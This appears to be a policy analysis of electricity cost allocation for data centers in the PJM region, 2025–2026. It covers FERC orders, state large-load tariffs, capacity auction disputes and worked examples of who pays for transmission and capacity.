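In the invented zone, a data center that needs new lines costing $100 million a year might request 1,000 megawatts but use only 500. Without an agreement, other customers would pay about $46 million more than before the data center arrived. If it had to pay for all 1,000 megawatts, other customers would pay about $5 million less than before. The requirement protects them only if the utility subtracts the data center's payments from what it charges everyone else. AES Ohio has promised to do so in a contract with Amazon.

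But such an agreement might not help when a data center arrives on time and its lines are expensive. In the $200 million example, the data center uses everything it requested, pays the normal rate and leaves $90 million a year for others to pay. FERC said it did not intend to change how PJM divides the cost of regional lines. It expected states to use the new information to decide which retail customers should pay.

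The Maryland Office of People's Counsel challenged this approach in July 2026, joined by Ohio's and Delaware's consumer advocates and the Illinois attorney general. They argued that states have no power to move costs from one supplier to another or across state lines. They also asked FERC to clarify how much data centers would owe under the agreements and to require prompt credits for customers who had already paid.

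The objection seems right for regional lines and for zones that several suppliers share. Better information would help a state most when one utility serves both the data center and the households that would otherwise pay for its lines.

### PJM's November 2026 proposal

On 14 August 2026, FERC paused the large-load case for 90 days so that PJM and the utilities could prepare their own proposals under section 205, with a deadline of 16 November (FERC 2026). The work was split because the utilities control the rules for dividing regional transmission costs, while PJM studies requests. The utilities said they expected to file standard cost recovery agreements, rates for the new services and possible penalties for customers that exceed their limits.

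PJM announced its part on the day of the deadline. *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026) describes a process that would study power plants and large loads together and take one year instead of two. Developers would have to show financial commitment earlier, to discourage speculative projects. Large loads would also get new transmission services.

Studying power plants and data centers together could reduce the need for new lines. If a 500-megawatt plant is close to a 500-megawatt data center, much of its power may not have to travel far. Separate studies could lead PJM to plan one set of upgrades to carry power away from the plant and another to bring power to the data center.

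Some large customers think the process would be too slow. In *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, written for an association of corporate energy buyers, Miller (2026) argues that it would delay both new plants and new customers. PJM's one-year process may be faster for plants but much slower for data centers than FERC had in mind. FERC's June order suggested that studying a large load's request should take no more than 60 to 90 days.

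PJM was one of five grid operators that sent FERC proposals (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). FERC's August order keeps the June case on hold, until FERC directs otherwise, for any company that filed its own proposal in time. The usual 60-day notice period for a section 205 filing would end in mid-January 2027. Even if FERC accepts PJM's new process, Maryland's complaint about regional lines would need a separate decision.

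## State rules for charging data centers, 2025 and 2026

States decide what utilities may charge retail customers, and since 2025 several PJM states have used this authority to write special rules for data centers. They usually use a large-load tariff, a set of prices and contract terms for very large customers only. These tariffs have multiplied across the country since early 2025, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory research covered in *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules* (Martucci, 2026).

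### What the terms guard against

Other customers pay more if a utility builds a line for a data center that never opens, uses less power than planned or closes early. Large-load tariffs reduce this risk in several ways:

- A separate customer class lets regulators see what large customers cost to serve and set their rates to match.
- A minimum payment charges the customer for most of the power it reserved, even if it uses less.
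- A long contract keeps the minimum in force for years.
- An exit fee covers some or all of the remaining payments if the customer leaves early.
- Collateral, such as cash or a bank's letter of credit, covers the payments if the customer goes bankrupt.
- Fees for studies and connection works discourage speculative requests and cover what the utility spends on projects that developers cancel.

The terms depend on each other. A 12-year payment promise from a company that owns nothing except the data center is worth little without collateral. The terms can also overlap. The Data Center Coalition, which represents Google, Amazon, Microsoft and others, urged Pennsylvania's regulators to make utilities justify contract length, minimum payments, exit terms and collateral as one package. The request is reasonable because a utility stands to lose less money when a customer has already paid for its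 own substation.

### How four states' rules compare

| Where | Size threshold | Minimum payment | Contract length | What the minimum covers | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEP Ohio | 25 MW, data centers only | Up to 85% of contracted demand | 8 years plus up to 4 of ramp-up | Wires | 23 July 2025 |
| Dominion, Virginia | 25 MW and steady use | 85% for wires, 60% for generation | 14 years, including up to 4 of ramp-up | Wires and power plants, but not PJM capacity costs | 1 January 2027 |
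| New Jersey | Regulator decides, 50 MW at most; data centers only | 85% of the supply requested | 10 years, unless the regulator decides otherwise | Electricity supply | Law signed 7 July 2026; rates still to come |
| Pennsylvania | Over 50 MW, or 100 MW for neighboring customers together | No binding figure | No binding figure | Each utility decides | Voluntary model, May 2026 |

Under AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*, the minimum rises with a data center's size, from 60 percent just above 25 megawatts to 85 percent at about 117 megawatts. Ohio's regulators treated data centers as a separate class because they saw "systematic, data center industry-wide risks," according to the order as quoted by EPRI, a power industry research institute. For example, if demand for computing fell, many data centers might cut their electricity use at the same time, while factories usually close for reasons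 specific to each one.

Under the Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025), the state's class includes any customer of at least 25 megawatts whose average use is at least 75 percent of its peak, regardless of industry. Most such customers are data centers, but a factory that runs day and night could also qualify.

The Virginia case produced some of the best evidence that data centers had been paying too little. Dominion calculated its 2024 return on the investment that serves each group of customers. A low return means that customers pay little compared with what it costs to serve them. Dominion earned 6.28 percent on the customers who will move into the new data center class and 20.75 percent on the large customers who will stay in the old one. For transmission alone, the returns were 3.01 and 22.41 percent. Only outdoor lighting had lower returns than the future data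 center class.

These figures depend on the study's formula for dividing shared costs, which differs from the one used in Dominion's actual transmission rates. The commission told Dominion to develop three alternatives for dividing the cost of power plants before its next rate review, in 2027. Clean Virginia's *State Corporation Commission Approves Dominion Rate Hike, Punts on Data Center Costs* (2025) criticized the delay. In the meantime, a typical household's bill was due to rise by $11.24 a month in 2026 and another $2.36 in 2027.

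New Jersey's law will take longer to affect bills. Under the New Jersey Legislature's *Assembly, No. 796* (2026), the state regulator has a year to write standards, and utilities then have 180 days to propose rates. If the regulator and utilities use all of that time, utilities will file their proposals in early January 2028. The regulator will also have to decide how an 85 percent minimum on "electricity supply" applies to a data center that buys from a competing retailer, whose prices the state does not set.

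A companion law requires utilities to get New Jersey's approval before building local transmission lines that they plan themselves. Such projects accounted for 79 percent of what the state's customers spent on transmission from 2008 to 2025, according to the New Jersey Governor's Office.

Maryland's 2025 data center law applied to customers that needed at least 100 megawatts and used 80 percent of it on average. The Utility RELIEF Act of 2026 lowered these thresholds to 25 megawatts and 60 percent, according to CCAN Action Fund's *Every Single Thing in Maryland's Utility RELIEF Act of 2026*. Regulators were still writing the detailed rules in 2026.

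Pennsylvania lets its utilities choose whether to adopt the state's model tariff, according to PA Environment Daily's *PUC Releases Final Order* (2026). The tariff includes guidance on deposits, contract lengths and exit terms, and a six-month target for connection studies, Utility Dive reported. In September 2026 the state commission said it would also consider how utilities set rates, what profits they may earn and when large customers should cut their use, according to *Pennsylvania PUC to consider ratemaking, ROE and curtailment* (DiGangi, 2026).

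### What a 500-megawatt customer owes

Suppose a data center reserves 500 megawatts, and the utility builds lines for it that cost $50 million a year. The utility charges $100,000 a year for each megawatt of demand, which is close to PJM's average transmission cost. The data center would pay the whole $50 million if it used all 500 megawatts, but it uses only 200, so it pays $20 million.

| Rule | Demand billed | Data center pays each year | Other customers pay each year |
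|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 200 MW | $20 million | $30 million |
| 65% minimum | 325 MW | $32.5 million | $17.5 million |
| 85% minimum | 425 MW | $42.5 million | $7.5 million |

AEP Ohio already had a 65 percent minimum (the middle row) before the new tariff, according to the law firm Vorys. In this example, the new tariff saves other customers $10 million a year compared with the old rule and $22.5 million compared with no rule.

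In Ohio, a customer can leave early only after the fifth year following its ramp-up, and must then pay an exit fee equal to three years of minimum payments, or $127.5 million in this example. The contract runs for eight years after the ramp-up, so a customer that leaves at the first opportunity pays as much as one that stays to the end.

Virginia gives customers more room to change their plans. With three years' notice, the data center could cut its reservation by 20 percent at no cost, which would lower its billed minimum for wires from 425 megawatts to 340. It could cut another 30 percent if a different customer took over that share. If it closed, it would owe all the remaining minimum payments except those for any share another customer had taken over.

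The two states also have different collateral rules. Virginia requires $1.5 million per megawatt, or $750 million for this data center, though a strong credit rating can reduce that to $225 million. Dominion releases a fourteenth of the collateral each year. AEP Ohio requires half of the contract's total minimum payments, or about $230 million in the example with a four-year ramp-up. It exempts customers that have a high credit rating and cash worth more than ten times the collateral. The largest technology companies probably qualify, so the requirement mainly affects smaller developers.

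None of these contracts lasts as long as the lines. If a data center closes when its contract ends, other customers will have to pay any unrecovered cost of the lines, unless new customers can use them.

### What happened in Ohio

AEP Ohio stopped accepting new data centers in central Ohio in 2023 because it could not tell how many of the requests were real. It proposed a special tariff in May 2024, and two rival settlements followed that October. Microsoft, Google, Amazon's data center business and a manufacturers' group were among the backers of one, according to the state's utility commission (PUCO, 2025). AEP Ohio, the commission's staff, Walmart and the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, which represents households, supported the other. The commission chose AEP Ohio's version in July 2025. The technology companies' version would have shifted more costs onto households, according to the Ohio Consumers'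 Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026).

Before the tariff, about 50 customers had asked AEP Ohio for a total of 30,000 megawatts, roughly three times New York City's peak demand, according to E&E News' *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*. When AEP Ohio asked them to pay $10,000 to $100,000 for a study, requests for about 13,000 megawatts remained. By February 2026, after seeing the full terms, developers had signed contracts for 5,642 megawatts. AEP Ohio presented this drop of more than 80 percent as proof that the tariff had filtered out speculative projects.

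According to Evans in *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*, the Ohio Manufacturers' Association, which opposes the tariff, replied that AEP had never used the 30,000-megawatt figure as a forecast. AEP's September 2025 submission to PJM partly supports this. In it, AEP counted only the 13,000 megawatts of paid requests and reduced them to 85 percent, or 11,100 megawatts (AEP, 2025). It is therefore fairer to compare those 13,000 megawatts with the 5,642 that developers signed for, a fall of 57 percent.

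That is still a large reduction, and it could keep AEP Ohio from building unneeded lines. But it can't have lowered any capacity price so far, because AEP had told PJM that the new demand would start in 2031, and PJM's auctions have only covered the years up to May 2029.

The tariff also leaves out most of the data center load that AEP Ohio has agreed to serve. The utility signed contracts for 12,219 megawatts before the tariff took effect, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*. That is 68 percent of the 17,861 megawatts under contract. These customers are exempt for now, but a pending rate case could change that. AEP Ohio's total peak demand in recent years has been between 8,000 and 10,500 megawatts.

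New Jersey and Virginia have similar exemptions. In New Jersey, data centers don't owe the 85 percent minimum on service that utilities approved before the law took effect. In Virginia, the 14-year contract and collateral requirements apply only to new customers who sign in January 2027 or later, so a developer could avoid them by signing in 2026. These exemptions preserve existing agreements, but they leave much of the current growth under older terms.

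Some of the projects that disappeared from Ohio may have been real. The Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) argues that the tariff's long contracts and steep exit penalties could drive investment to other states. The effect on households depends on where a data center goes. A move to Texas removes its demand from PJM, while a move to Pennsylvania spares AEP Ohio the cost of new lines but leaves PJM needing as much capacity as before.

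The manufacturers' association has challenged the tariff in the Ohio Supreme Court. It argues that a utility should not single out an industry and that regulators relied on speculation about future demand. In March 2026, the Consumers' Counsel filed a brief defending the tariff, according to Scioto Post's *Battle at the Supreme Court* (2026).

### Why capacity prices are harder to control

Most of these rules protect households from paying for wires that a data center does not use, but they do much less about capacity costs. In the 500-megawatt example, the data center pays for 425 megawatts of wires but only 200 megawatts of capacity, because its capacity charge is based on its share of peak demand.

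Suppose PJM had counted the data center at 85 percent of its contract, as AEP proposed, and bought 425 megawatts of capacity for it. At $325 per megawatt-day, the unused 225 megawatts would cost about $26.7 million a year. Other customers would pay this, less whatever PJM recovered by selling the extra capacity in a follow-up auction. Virginia's new rate would not prevent this, because the commission granted Dominion's request to leave PJM capacity costs out of the minimum payment.

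Better forecasts would reduce that cost. But a data center that uses all the power it reserved can still raise the capacity price for everyone, or add to the shortage when the price is already at the cap.

In July 2026, the ratings agency Moody's criticized PJM's current system because it "socializes new build costs across all customers" (Lichtenberg 2026, *The AI boom’s hidden electricity bill*). Moody's contrasted PJM with markets where large new customers must sign supply contracts that pay for new plants over time. A state where one utility supplies all the power can impose such a contract through the retail rate. In a state with competing suppliers, the utility can set terms for using its wires, but the data center may buy its power from someone else.

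A single state also can't protect its residents from the costs of data centers elsewhere, as Maryland's dispute over regional transmission lines shows. Dennis Deters, a commissioner who approved the AEP Ohio tariff, warned that "Ohio is not on an island," Utility Dive reported.

Two states have tried to charge data centers for more than the cost of power lines. Maryland's 2026 law requires regulators to determine whether a data center has caused capacity or transmission costs, directly or indirectly, according to Lapp (2026), head of the state's Office of People's Counsel. Regulators could then try to recover those costs through the data center's retail rate. But they would have to estimate how much one customer had changed the price in a capacity auction covering 13 states, and they could charge only data centers in Maryland.

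New Jersey's law lets data centers pay other customers to use less power at peak times. For example, a data center that adds 100 megawatts of demand could pay for home batteries and efficiency improvements that cut peak demand by 100 megawatts in the same utility's area. If PJM included both changes in its forecast, it would need no more capacity than before, and the price would not rise. The data center would also owe less for capacity.

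The value of New Jersey's program depends on whether the reductions are real and whether PJM accepts them. To help verify that reductions are real, the state's law requires measurements at the times that matter and forbids customers from counting a reduction twice. The state can't control whether PJM accepts them. The program is voluntary, although data centers must make some commitment to be flexible. Those that pay for enough reductions can lower their share of any costs from PJM's planned backstop procurement, a one-time purchase of new capacity.

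### Utilities that want to own power plants again

High capacity prices have also revived proposals to pay for power plants the older way, through utility ownership. In several PJM states, utilities gave up most of their plants when lawmakers opened generation to competition. The R Street Institute reports that some of these utilities now want state approval to build and own plants again, and that their main argument is recent auction results.

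Under traditional utility ownership, customers pay the cost of the plant plus a regulated profit, and receive what it earns in PJM's markets. Suppose a plant costs $400 million a year, including the utility's profit. If it earns $500 million, customers save $100 million, but if it earns $250 million, they pay the $150 million difference. The owner of an independent plant takes both the gain and the loss. Under utility ownership, households therefore bear the loss if a plant turns out to be unnecessary.

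AEP Ohio kept a share in the company that owns two 1950s coal plants, one in Ohio and one in Indiana. When the plants lost money in 2018 and 2019, AEP Ohio charged its customers $74.5 million. The Ohio Supreme Court unanimously upheld the charges in April 2026, according to WYSU's *Ohio Supreme Court rejects $74.5 million refund for coal plant riders* (2026).

The Consumers' Counsel and the manufacturers' association had sought refunds. Court News Ohio's *Customer Charges for Operating Older Power Plants Upheld* reports that a draft audit had called the arrangement "not in the best interest of AEP Ohio customers." The final audit omitted that sentence and found AEP's conduct prudent. The auditor's witness testified that removing it did not change the overall findings.

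R Street argues that PJM's lower January 2026 forecast weakens the utilities' case by casting doubt on their earlier demand predictions. The shortfall in the July 2026 auction has since weakened that argument. The shortfall shows that PJM needs more capacity, but that alone doesn't mean households should guarantee a plant's cost for several decades, especially when much of the demand comes from customers who may leave sooner.

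Virginia never fully gave up utility ownership of power plants, and its new rate class shifts part of this risk to data centers. Large customers who sign up from 2027 must pay for at least 60 percent of the generation they reserve, even if they buy power from a competing supplier. The state commission reasoned that Dominion has to plan years ahead for customers who might later switch. On the day it created the class, the commission also approved a Dominion gas plant in Chesterfield County to help meet growing demand, Jones reported in Virginia Scope.

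Some large customers can pay Dominion a price based on PJM's wholesale market instead of the standard rate. When the market price is low, they pay less toward Dominion's own plants, and other customers may have to pay more. The commission told Dominion to limit these arrangements to the amount of energy and capacity it has to buy from the market anyway.

If a customer that had reserved 500 megawatts closed its data center, it would still owe generation payments on 300 megawatts until its 14-year contract ended. Dominion could sell the unused power in PJM's markets, but other customers would bear the risk that the price was too low to cover the rest of the plant's cost. A new gas plant can run for 30 years or more, so they would bear that risk long after the contract ended.

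## August to November 2025: the arguments over who should pay

State regulators can make a data center pay for its own lines, but changing how the region buys capacity requires a decision by PJM and approval from FERC. On 8 August 2025, PJM's board opened a fast-track process on large loads. Mills (2025), the board's chair, told members that PJM expected peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts from 2024 to 2030, about 30 of them from data centers, but warned of "a large cone of uncertainty" around future growth. The board hoped to file new rules with FERC in December, in time for the 2028/2029 auction.

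The main dispute was over what PJM should do when it doesn't have enough capacity for both new data centers and everyone else. According to Advanced Energy United (2025), a clean energy trade group, PJM could require data centers to bring their own power plants, connect them on the condition that they cut their use in emergencies, or make them wait until supply catches up. It could also connect them on the same terms as everyone else and accept a higher risk of blackouts.

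### PJM's first idea

PJM presented its first idea at a workshop on 18 August, in *Large Load Additions PJM Conceptual Proposal and Request for Member Feedback* (Bresler and Horger, 2025). If PJM expected a shortage, it would class some new data centers as "non-capacity-backed load." PJM would buy no capacity for these data centers, so they would pay for transmission but not for capacity. In an emergency, they would lose power before PJM called on most of the customers it pays to cut their use.

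The proposal applied to new users of 50 megawatts or more, except critical ones such as hospitals. A data center could avoid it by bringing new power plants or by joining PJM's existing program that pays customers to cut demand. PJM hoped for volunteers but would impose the proposal if too few came forward.

In PJM's example, the region needs 135,000 megawatts of capacity and has 130,000. New large loads total 7,500 megawatts. Of these, 500 have arranged their own supply or agreed to cut their use, and 2,500 volunteer to go without capacity. PJM is still 2,500 megawatts short, so it divides that shortfall among utility areas according to how much of the remaining 4,500 megawatts of new large loads each has. An area with 1,500 of those megawatts would have to find 833 megawatts of load to go without capacity.

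PJM argued that data centers could profit from this. At $325 per megawatt-day, they would avoid paying $118,625 a year for each megawatt. Diesel for a backup generator would cost about $284 per megawatt-hour, so a data center could run its generators for 417 hours a year before the fuel cost more than the payments it avoided. If it ran them for 50 hours, a 500-megawatt data center would save about $52 million a year, not counting other costs of running the generators.

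Other customers would face a lower risk of blackouts, but they might pay more. Suppose PJM needs 150,000 megawatts, can buy only 146,000, and exempts 4,000 megawatts of new data centers. If the price stays at $325 per megawatt-day, power plants still receive $17.3 billion a year, and other customers have to pay the roughly $460 million that the data centers would have contributed. The price would have to fall by about $9 before those customers paid less.

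PJM expected that exempting data centers could lower the auction price by removing demand. By January 2026, its board expected the shortage to be too large for that to work. The board decided to keep new data centers in the auction because exempting them would shift their capacity costs to existing customers (Mills, 2026, *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path*).

### Objections and revisions

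Technology companies had just begun to endorse occasionally cutting data centers' power use to make better use of the existing grid, according to Latitude Media. They objected when PJM proposed to require it. The Data Center Coalition argued that the plan "exceeds PJM's jurisdiction," according to Energy Central's *PJM Interconnection's "Non-Capacity-Backed Load" (NCBL) Plan Panned* (2025). Exelon, which owns several utilities in the region, argued that national reliability standards do not let a grid operator plan routine blackouts for one class of customer instead of securing enough supply.

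The market monitor doubted that the idea would work because it thought data centers that want power 99.999 percent of the time, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year, were unlikely to accept being cut off. PJM answered that backup generators could keep them running. But one supplier, whose name PJM withheld in its *Stakeholder Comments* (2025), replied that data centers would have to buy extra backup equipment when generating equipment was already scarce. The supplier also pointed out that many utilities have a legal duty to serve their customers.

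Another unnamed commenter saw "many advantages" in the idea, and a coalition of industrial customers supported the idea and wanted PJM to extend it to existing and smaller users (Horger, 2025, *Large Load Additions Stakeholder Feedback*). PJM acknowledged that it had no authority to refuse new data centers or order new power plants. But it still had to keep the grid running, and it warned that leaving the rules unchanged would increase the risk of blackouts for everyone.

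On 15 September, PJM exempted data centers that were already operating and left utilities, suppliers and states to choose which other large loads, including factories, would go without capacity. PJM limited the total load going without capacity to the size of the shortage or the amount of new large load, whichever was smaller. In an example from *Large Load Additions PJM CIFP initial proposal and Alternatives considered* (Horger, 2025), PJM is 2,500 megawatts short. If new large loads total 3,000 megawatts, PJM removes 2,500 from the auction and the price falls below its maximum. If they total 500, PJM removes all 500 but is still 2,000 short, so the price stays at the maximum.

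These changes did not persuade the critics, and PJM dropped the mandatory part on 1 October. Large loads could instead volunteer to go without capacity under an existing program for customers that cut their use when energy prices are high. PJM also proposed a ten-month fast track for connecting up to ten power projects a year (Horger, 2025, *Large Load Additions CIFP Update*). Each project had to be larger than 500 megawatts, have a sponsor such as a state government, and start operating within three years of applying. By November, PJM was offering the fast track to plants with contracts to supply new large loads (Horger, 2025, *PJM CIFP Package Stage 3 Large Load Additions*).

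### The case for bringing new plants

The market monitor wanted PJM to put large new data centers in a queue and connect each one only when there were enough power plants and lines to serve it reliably. A data center could skip the wait by bringing its own new generation. Monitoring Analytics' *IMM CIFP Large Load Additions (LLA) Proposal* (2025) set several conditions:

- The plants must supply enough credited capacity to cover the data center's demand plus a reserve margin.
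- PJM must be able to deliver their power to the data center.
- They must be available for as long as the data center needs them, and not only for a few hours a day.
- They must never have sold capacity in a PJM auction.

A 500-megawatt data center would need well over 500 megawatts of gas turbines, because PJM credits turbines with less than their full capacity and the plant must also cover the reserve margin. The data center would connect only when the plant was ready. Both would take part in the capacity auction, so supply and demand would rise together and other customers' prices should change little.

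The monitor excluded plants that had already sold capacity because a contract with one of them adds no supply. If a data center buys the output of an existing nuclear plant, other customers have to replace that output, probably from a newer and more expensive plant. The unnamed supplier that opposed PJM's first idea agreed with the monitor about this, though it wanted PJM to encourage data centers to bring plants rather than require them to.

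PJM's best practical objection to the monitor's proposal was that many data centers would have to wait for a new power plant. Large plants take five to seven years, according to Jon Gordon of Advanced Energy United, quoted by Utility Dive. The monitor argued that PJM should not promise power it does not have. A long wait would also push some data centers to other regions, which would help hold down capacity costs for PJM's households, but some communities would lose the investment.

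### What states, utilities and companies proposed

The governor of Pennsylvania, the Data Center Coalition and the utility companies Exelon and PPL offered a joint proposal, which the governors of Virginia, New Jersey and Maryland also supported. Under the *Executive Summary of Joint Proposal by Governors, DCC, Exelon, PPL* (2025), data centers could choose to bring their own electricity supply. In return, PJM and participating states would speed up their connections and permits. The proposal would also extend the price collar for a year and let data centers volunteer to cut their electricity use for 24 to 240 hours a year.

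This proposal had a looser test for new supply than the monitor's. A data center could count an expansion of an existing plant, a plant it had saved from closing, or one that had failed to sell capacity in the latest auction. Saving a plant helps if it would otherwise have closed, and the group proposed an independent audit to check this. But high capacity prices had already led several owners to withdraw retirement plans, so some plants might have stayed open without a data center's support.

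Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined the plant owners Calpine, Constellation and Talen in a separate proposal. In *Joint Stakeholder Options* (2025), they asked PJM to count a data center in its forecast only if it had made a verifiable commitment, such as a service agreement, collateral or a large investment in infrastructure. They also wanted new ways for customers to reduce demand. If PJM was still short, their *Joint Stakeholder Package* (2025) would let it buy capacity at prices fixed for several years. This option would expire after the 2031/2032 auction.

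Consumer advocates from Pennsylvania and Maryland and a group of state legislators working with NRDC also made proposals. According to Mills, both proposals would have let data centers connect without bringing new supply, but required them to cut their electricity use early in an emergency. The board later adopted a version that, unlike PJM's first idea, did not excuse these data centers from paying for capacity.

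### The vote on 19 November

PJM's members voted on 12 proposals on 19 November. Each of the five sectors had one vote, divided according to the share of its voting members in favor, so a proposal needed about 3.33 of the 5 votes, or two-thirds, to pass. PJM's *Members Committee Two Hundred Seventy-second Meeting* (2025) gives the results.

| Sponsor | Votes in favor, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Southern Maryland Electric Cooperative | 2.333 |
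| Market monitor | 1.994 |
| PJM | 1.933 |
| Pennsylvania's governor, Data Center Coalition, Exelon and PPL | 1.904 |
| LS Power, a plant owner | 1.176 |
| Pennsylvania and Maryland consumer advocates | 1.123 |
| State legislators and NRDC | 1.012 |
| Amazon, Google, Microsoft and plant owners | 0.836 |
| East Kentucky Power Cooperative | 0.574 |
| Dominion | 0.426 |
| PSEG, the parent of PSE&G | 0.412 |
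| Coalition of demand-reduction companies | 0.261 |

The proposal that came closest dealt only with customers that cut their use when energy prices rise, so members could support it without settling the larger dispute. Members voted on each proposal separately, so they could support several similar ones. Two sets of PJM's *Supplemental Voting Results* (2025) show how the sectors divided on the monitor's proposal and PJM's own, with votes for and against in brackets.

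| Sector | Monitor's proposal | PJM's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Large users and consumer advocates | 80% (8–2) | 10% (1–9) |
| Local distributors, mostly public or cooperative | 94% (16–1) | 56% (5–4) |
| Transmission owners | 0% (0–8) | 25% (2–6) |
| Plant owners | 4% (1–25) | 38% (10–16) |
| Other suppliers, including traders and developers | 21% (3–11) | 64% (9–5) |

Opposition from plant and transmission owners was enough to defeat the monitor's proposal, which would have received only 3.038 votes even with unanimous support in the other three sectors. Eight state consumer advocates supported it, Kentucky's opposed it and Indiana's abstained. Nine of these ten advocates opposed PJM's proposal. Amazon voted for PJM's proposal and against the monitor's.

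Members' votes largely matched their financial interests, though the results don't show their reasons. The monitor's plan would have stopped new data centers from raising the price that existing power plants receive, and it could have delayed utilities' growth. PJM's proposal required less of data centers but gave consumer advocates little protection from higher prices.

The percentages also make support for some proposals look broader than it was. Only 118 of 520 eligible members attended, and abstentions did not count. When local distributors voted on PJM's proposal, 24 of the 33 who attended abstained, so five yes votes counted as 56 percent of the sector's vote.

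Because the vote was advisory, PJM's board could still choose a plan, and it did so in January 2026.

### The monitor goes to FERC

On 25 November, six days after the vote, the monitor filed a complaint asking FERC to rule that PJM could add large new data centers only when it could serve them reliably. The complaint cited FERC rules that give a regional grid operator sole authority to approve or deny requests for transmission service (Monitoring Analytics, 2025), but PJM had told members that it had no authority over new customers' connections.

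The Pennsylvania Office of Consumer Advocate (2026), together with advocates in Delaware, Ohio and Illinois, called the complaint "timely and necessary." According to Utility Dive, opponents argued that it was flawed, would add uncertainty and would slow other cases on large loads.

FERC unanimously denied the complaint on 23 March 2026, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026). The monitor had filed under section 206, and according to NYSRC's *FERC Denies PJM IMM Large Loads Complaint* (2026), FERC found that it had shown neither that PJM's rules were unlawful nor that PJM was breaking them. The ruling did not settle whether PJM should ask data centers to bring new power plants, but it left the monitor with no way to force a decision.

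### A separate auction for data centers

By July 2026, Monitoring Analytics was recommending that PJM remove data centers from the main capacity auction and buy capacity for them in a separate auction. In the example of 100 units of capacity at $100 each, a data center that needed one more unit at $200 doubled the original customers' bill from $10,000 to $20,000. With separate auctions, the original customers would still pay $10,000.

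The data center pays $200 either way, but the original customers no longer pay the owners of existing plants an extra $10,000. By the monitor's figures, an auction without data centers would have cost $10.1 billion for 2028/2029. In the actual auction, customers other than data centers owe roughly $14.3 billion, so separate auctions could have saved them about $4.2 billion.

These savings depend on keeping existing plants in the main auction. If their owners could sell to data centers at the higher price, many would, and the main auction would run short. PJM would need rules on which plants could sell in which auction, and plant owners would probably challenge those rules. A separate auction also wouldn't itself build any plants, so it might not find enough capacity. PJM would then have to decide again whether to connect the data centers anyway.

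In September 2025, when some commenters suggested splitting the auction, PJM replied that the price reflected the cost of reliability for all customers. It said that dividing that cost among individual customers was up to utilities, suppliers and states.

### Who causes the cost

The monitor and its supporters argue that, under cost causation, data centers should pay for the new plants that their growth requires. Data centers account for nearly all of the growth in demand that PJM expects, so without them the region would need far fewer new plants.

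But at peak demand, a megawatt used by a data center strains the grid no more than a megawatt used by about 330 homes. The unnamed supplier objected to treating data centers differently "based solely on their size and when they showed up."

Equal treatment is a good rule for deciding who should cut back, because the saving is the same whoever does it, but it is a weaker guide to who should pay when new plants cost much more than existing ones. Households that use no more electricity than before did not create the need to expand, but they do share the cost of replacing old plants. Cost causation therefore does not make data centers responsible for every new plant or the whole price increase.

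### Paying the same price as everyone else

Data centers already pay for capacity. The power company Vistra also pointed out that large users already had ways to arrange their own capacity, according to Horger's summary of its comments.

A data center can still pay much less than it costs others. The monitor estimated that data centers added $9.3 billion to the cost of the July 2024 auction. At that auction's main price, data centers would pay about $780 million for the 7,927 megawatts of data center demand in the forecast. Other customers therefore paid the rest of the increase, roughly $11 for each dollar that data centers would pay.

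Most of this money was a transfer from customers to plant owners, not the cost of building anything. In most markets, new buyers don't compensate existing ones for driving up the price. Someone who moves to a popular town owes nothing to the tenants whose rents go up. But high rents can lead people to move or builders to add homes. Households cannot leave the capacity market, PJM decides how much to buy for them, and new plants take years to come online. These differences are a better case for protecting households than the price increase alone.

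When the auction price is at the cap, another data center can't raise it further but does add to the shortage. A cap can therefore limit households' bills while leaving their power supply at risk, so the dispute was also about who should lose power first.

### Whether special treatment is discrimination

The Data Center Coalition, Calpine and Vistra argued that PJM's first proposal was unlawfully discriminatory. Two identical 100-megawatt data centers could have received different service just because one opened a month later. A new factory could also be as large as a data center and place the same demands on the grid.

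The first objection is harder to answer than the second because PJM's 50-megawatt threshold covered large users in any industry. The board later defended special rules by arguing that data centers combine a size and speed of growth that PJM had not previously seen at scale (Mills, 2026). A 500-megawatt user can open faster than anyone can build a power plant to serve it, while household demand grows gradually and is easier to plan for.

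That is a good reason to set different connection terms for large users, especially during a shortage. It is less clearly a reason to charge them more once they have brought enough new supply. A rule based on a user's size, speed and whether it has secured supply would fit the problem better than one that names data centers, and would probably be easier to defend.

### Whether high prices attract plants

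Calpine objected that removing data centers from the auction would suppress prices. An unnamed company that supplies power and develops solar and storage projects made the same case in more detail. It argued that investors have no reason to build new plants if prices during a shortage do not reflect what those plants cost. On this view, protecting customers from high prices now leads to higher prices and more blackouts later.

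PJM replied that even if it excluded data centers, the price at its reliability requirement would exceed what a new plant needed to earn from the capacity market. It also thought data centers at risk of being cut off might have more reason to pay for new plants than those facing a high price.

The evidence up to July 2026 supports the critics of relying on price alone. Prices at the cap had brought few new plants, though developers had had little time to respond. The board reached a similar conclusion in January 2026, noting that many projects with signed connection agreements were not moving quickly to construction despite record prices.

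Some plant owners seemed to accept that one year of high prices was not enough for developers. Calpine, Constellation and Talen defended competitive markets, but their proposal with the technology companies included prices fixed for several years. Fixed prices would give developers more certainty without requiring PJM to pay every existing plant more, but they would also commit someone to paying for longer.

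### Who pays if AI demand falls short

The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025) warned in October that a data center "land rush" posed extraordinary risks to existing customers. Utilities had sharply increased the data center demand they reported to PJM, and PJM would use the new forecast to plan transmission lines and decide how much capacity to buy. If much of the demand did not appear, existing customers could pay billions of dollars for supply that nobody needed.

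How much customers would lose depends on the contract. Under a one-year auction, they might pay too much for that year, but the plant's owner takes most of the long-term risk. If data centers don't arrive, the extra plant lowers later prices for households. Under a long-term contract, customers may take the loss instead. For example, if they have promised a 1,000-megawatt plant $500 per megawatt-day and the market price falls to $100, they overpay by $146 million a year.

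Technology companies proposed reducing this risk by counting only data centers with firm commitments. This would remove many speculative projects, but a company with a signed contract can still use less power than it expected or close before a new plant has paid for itself.

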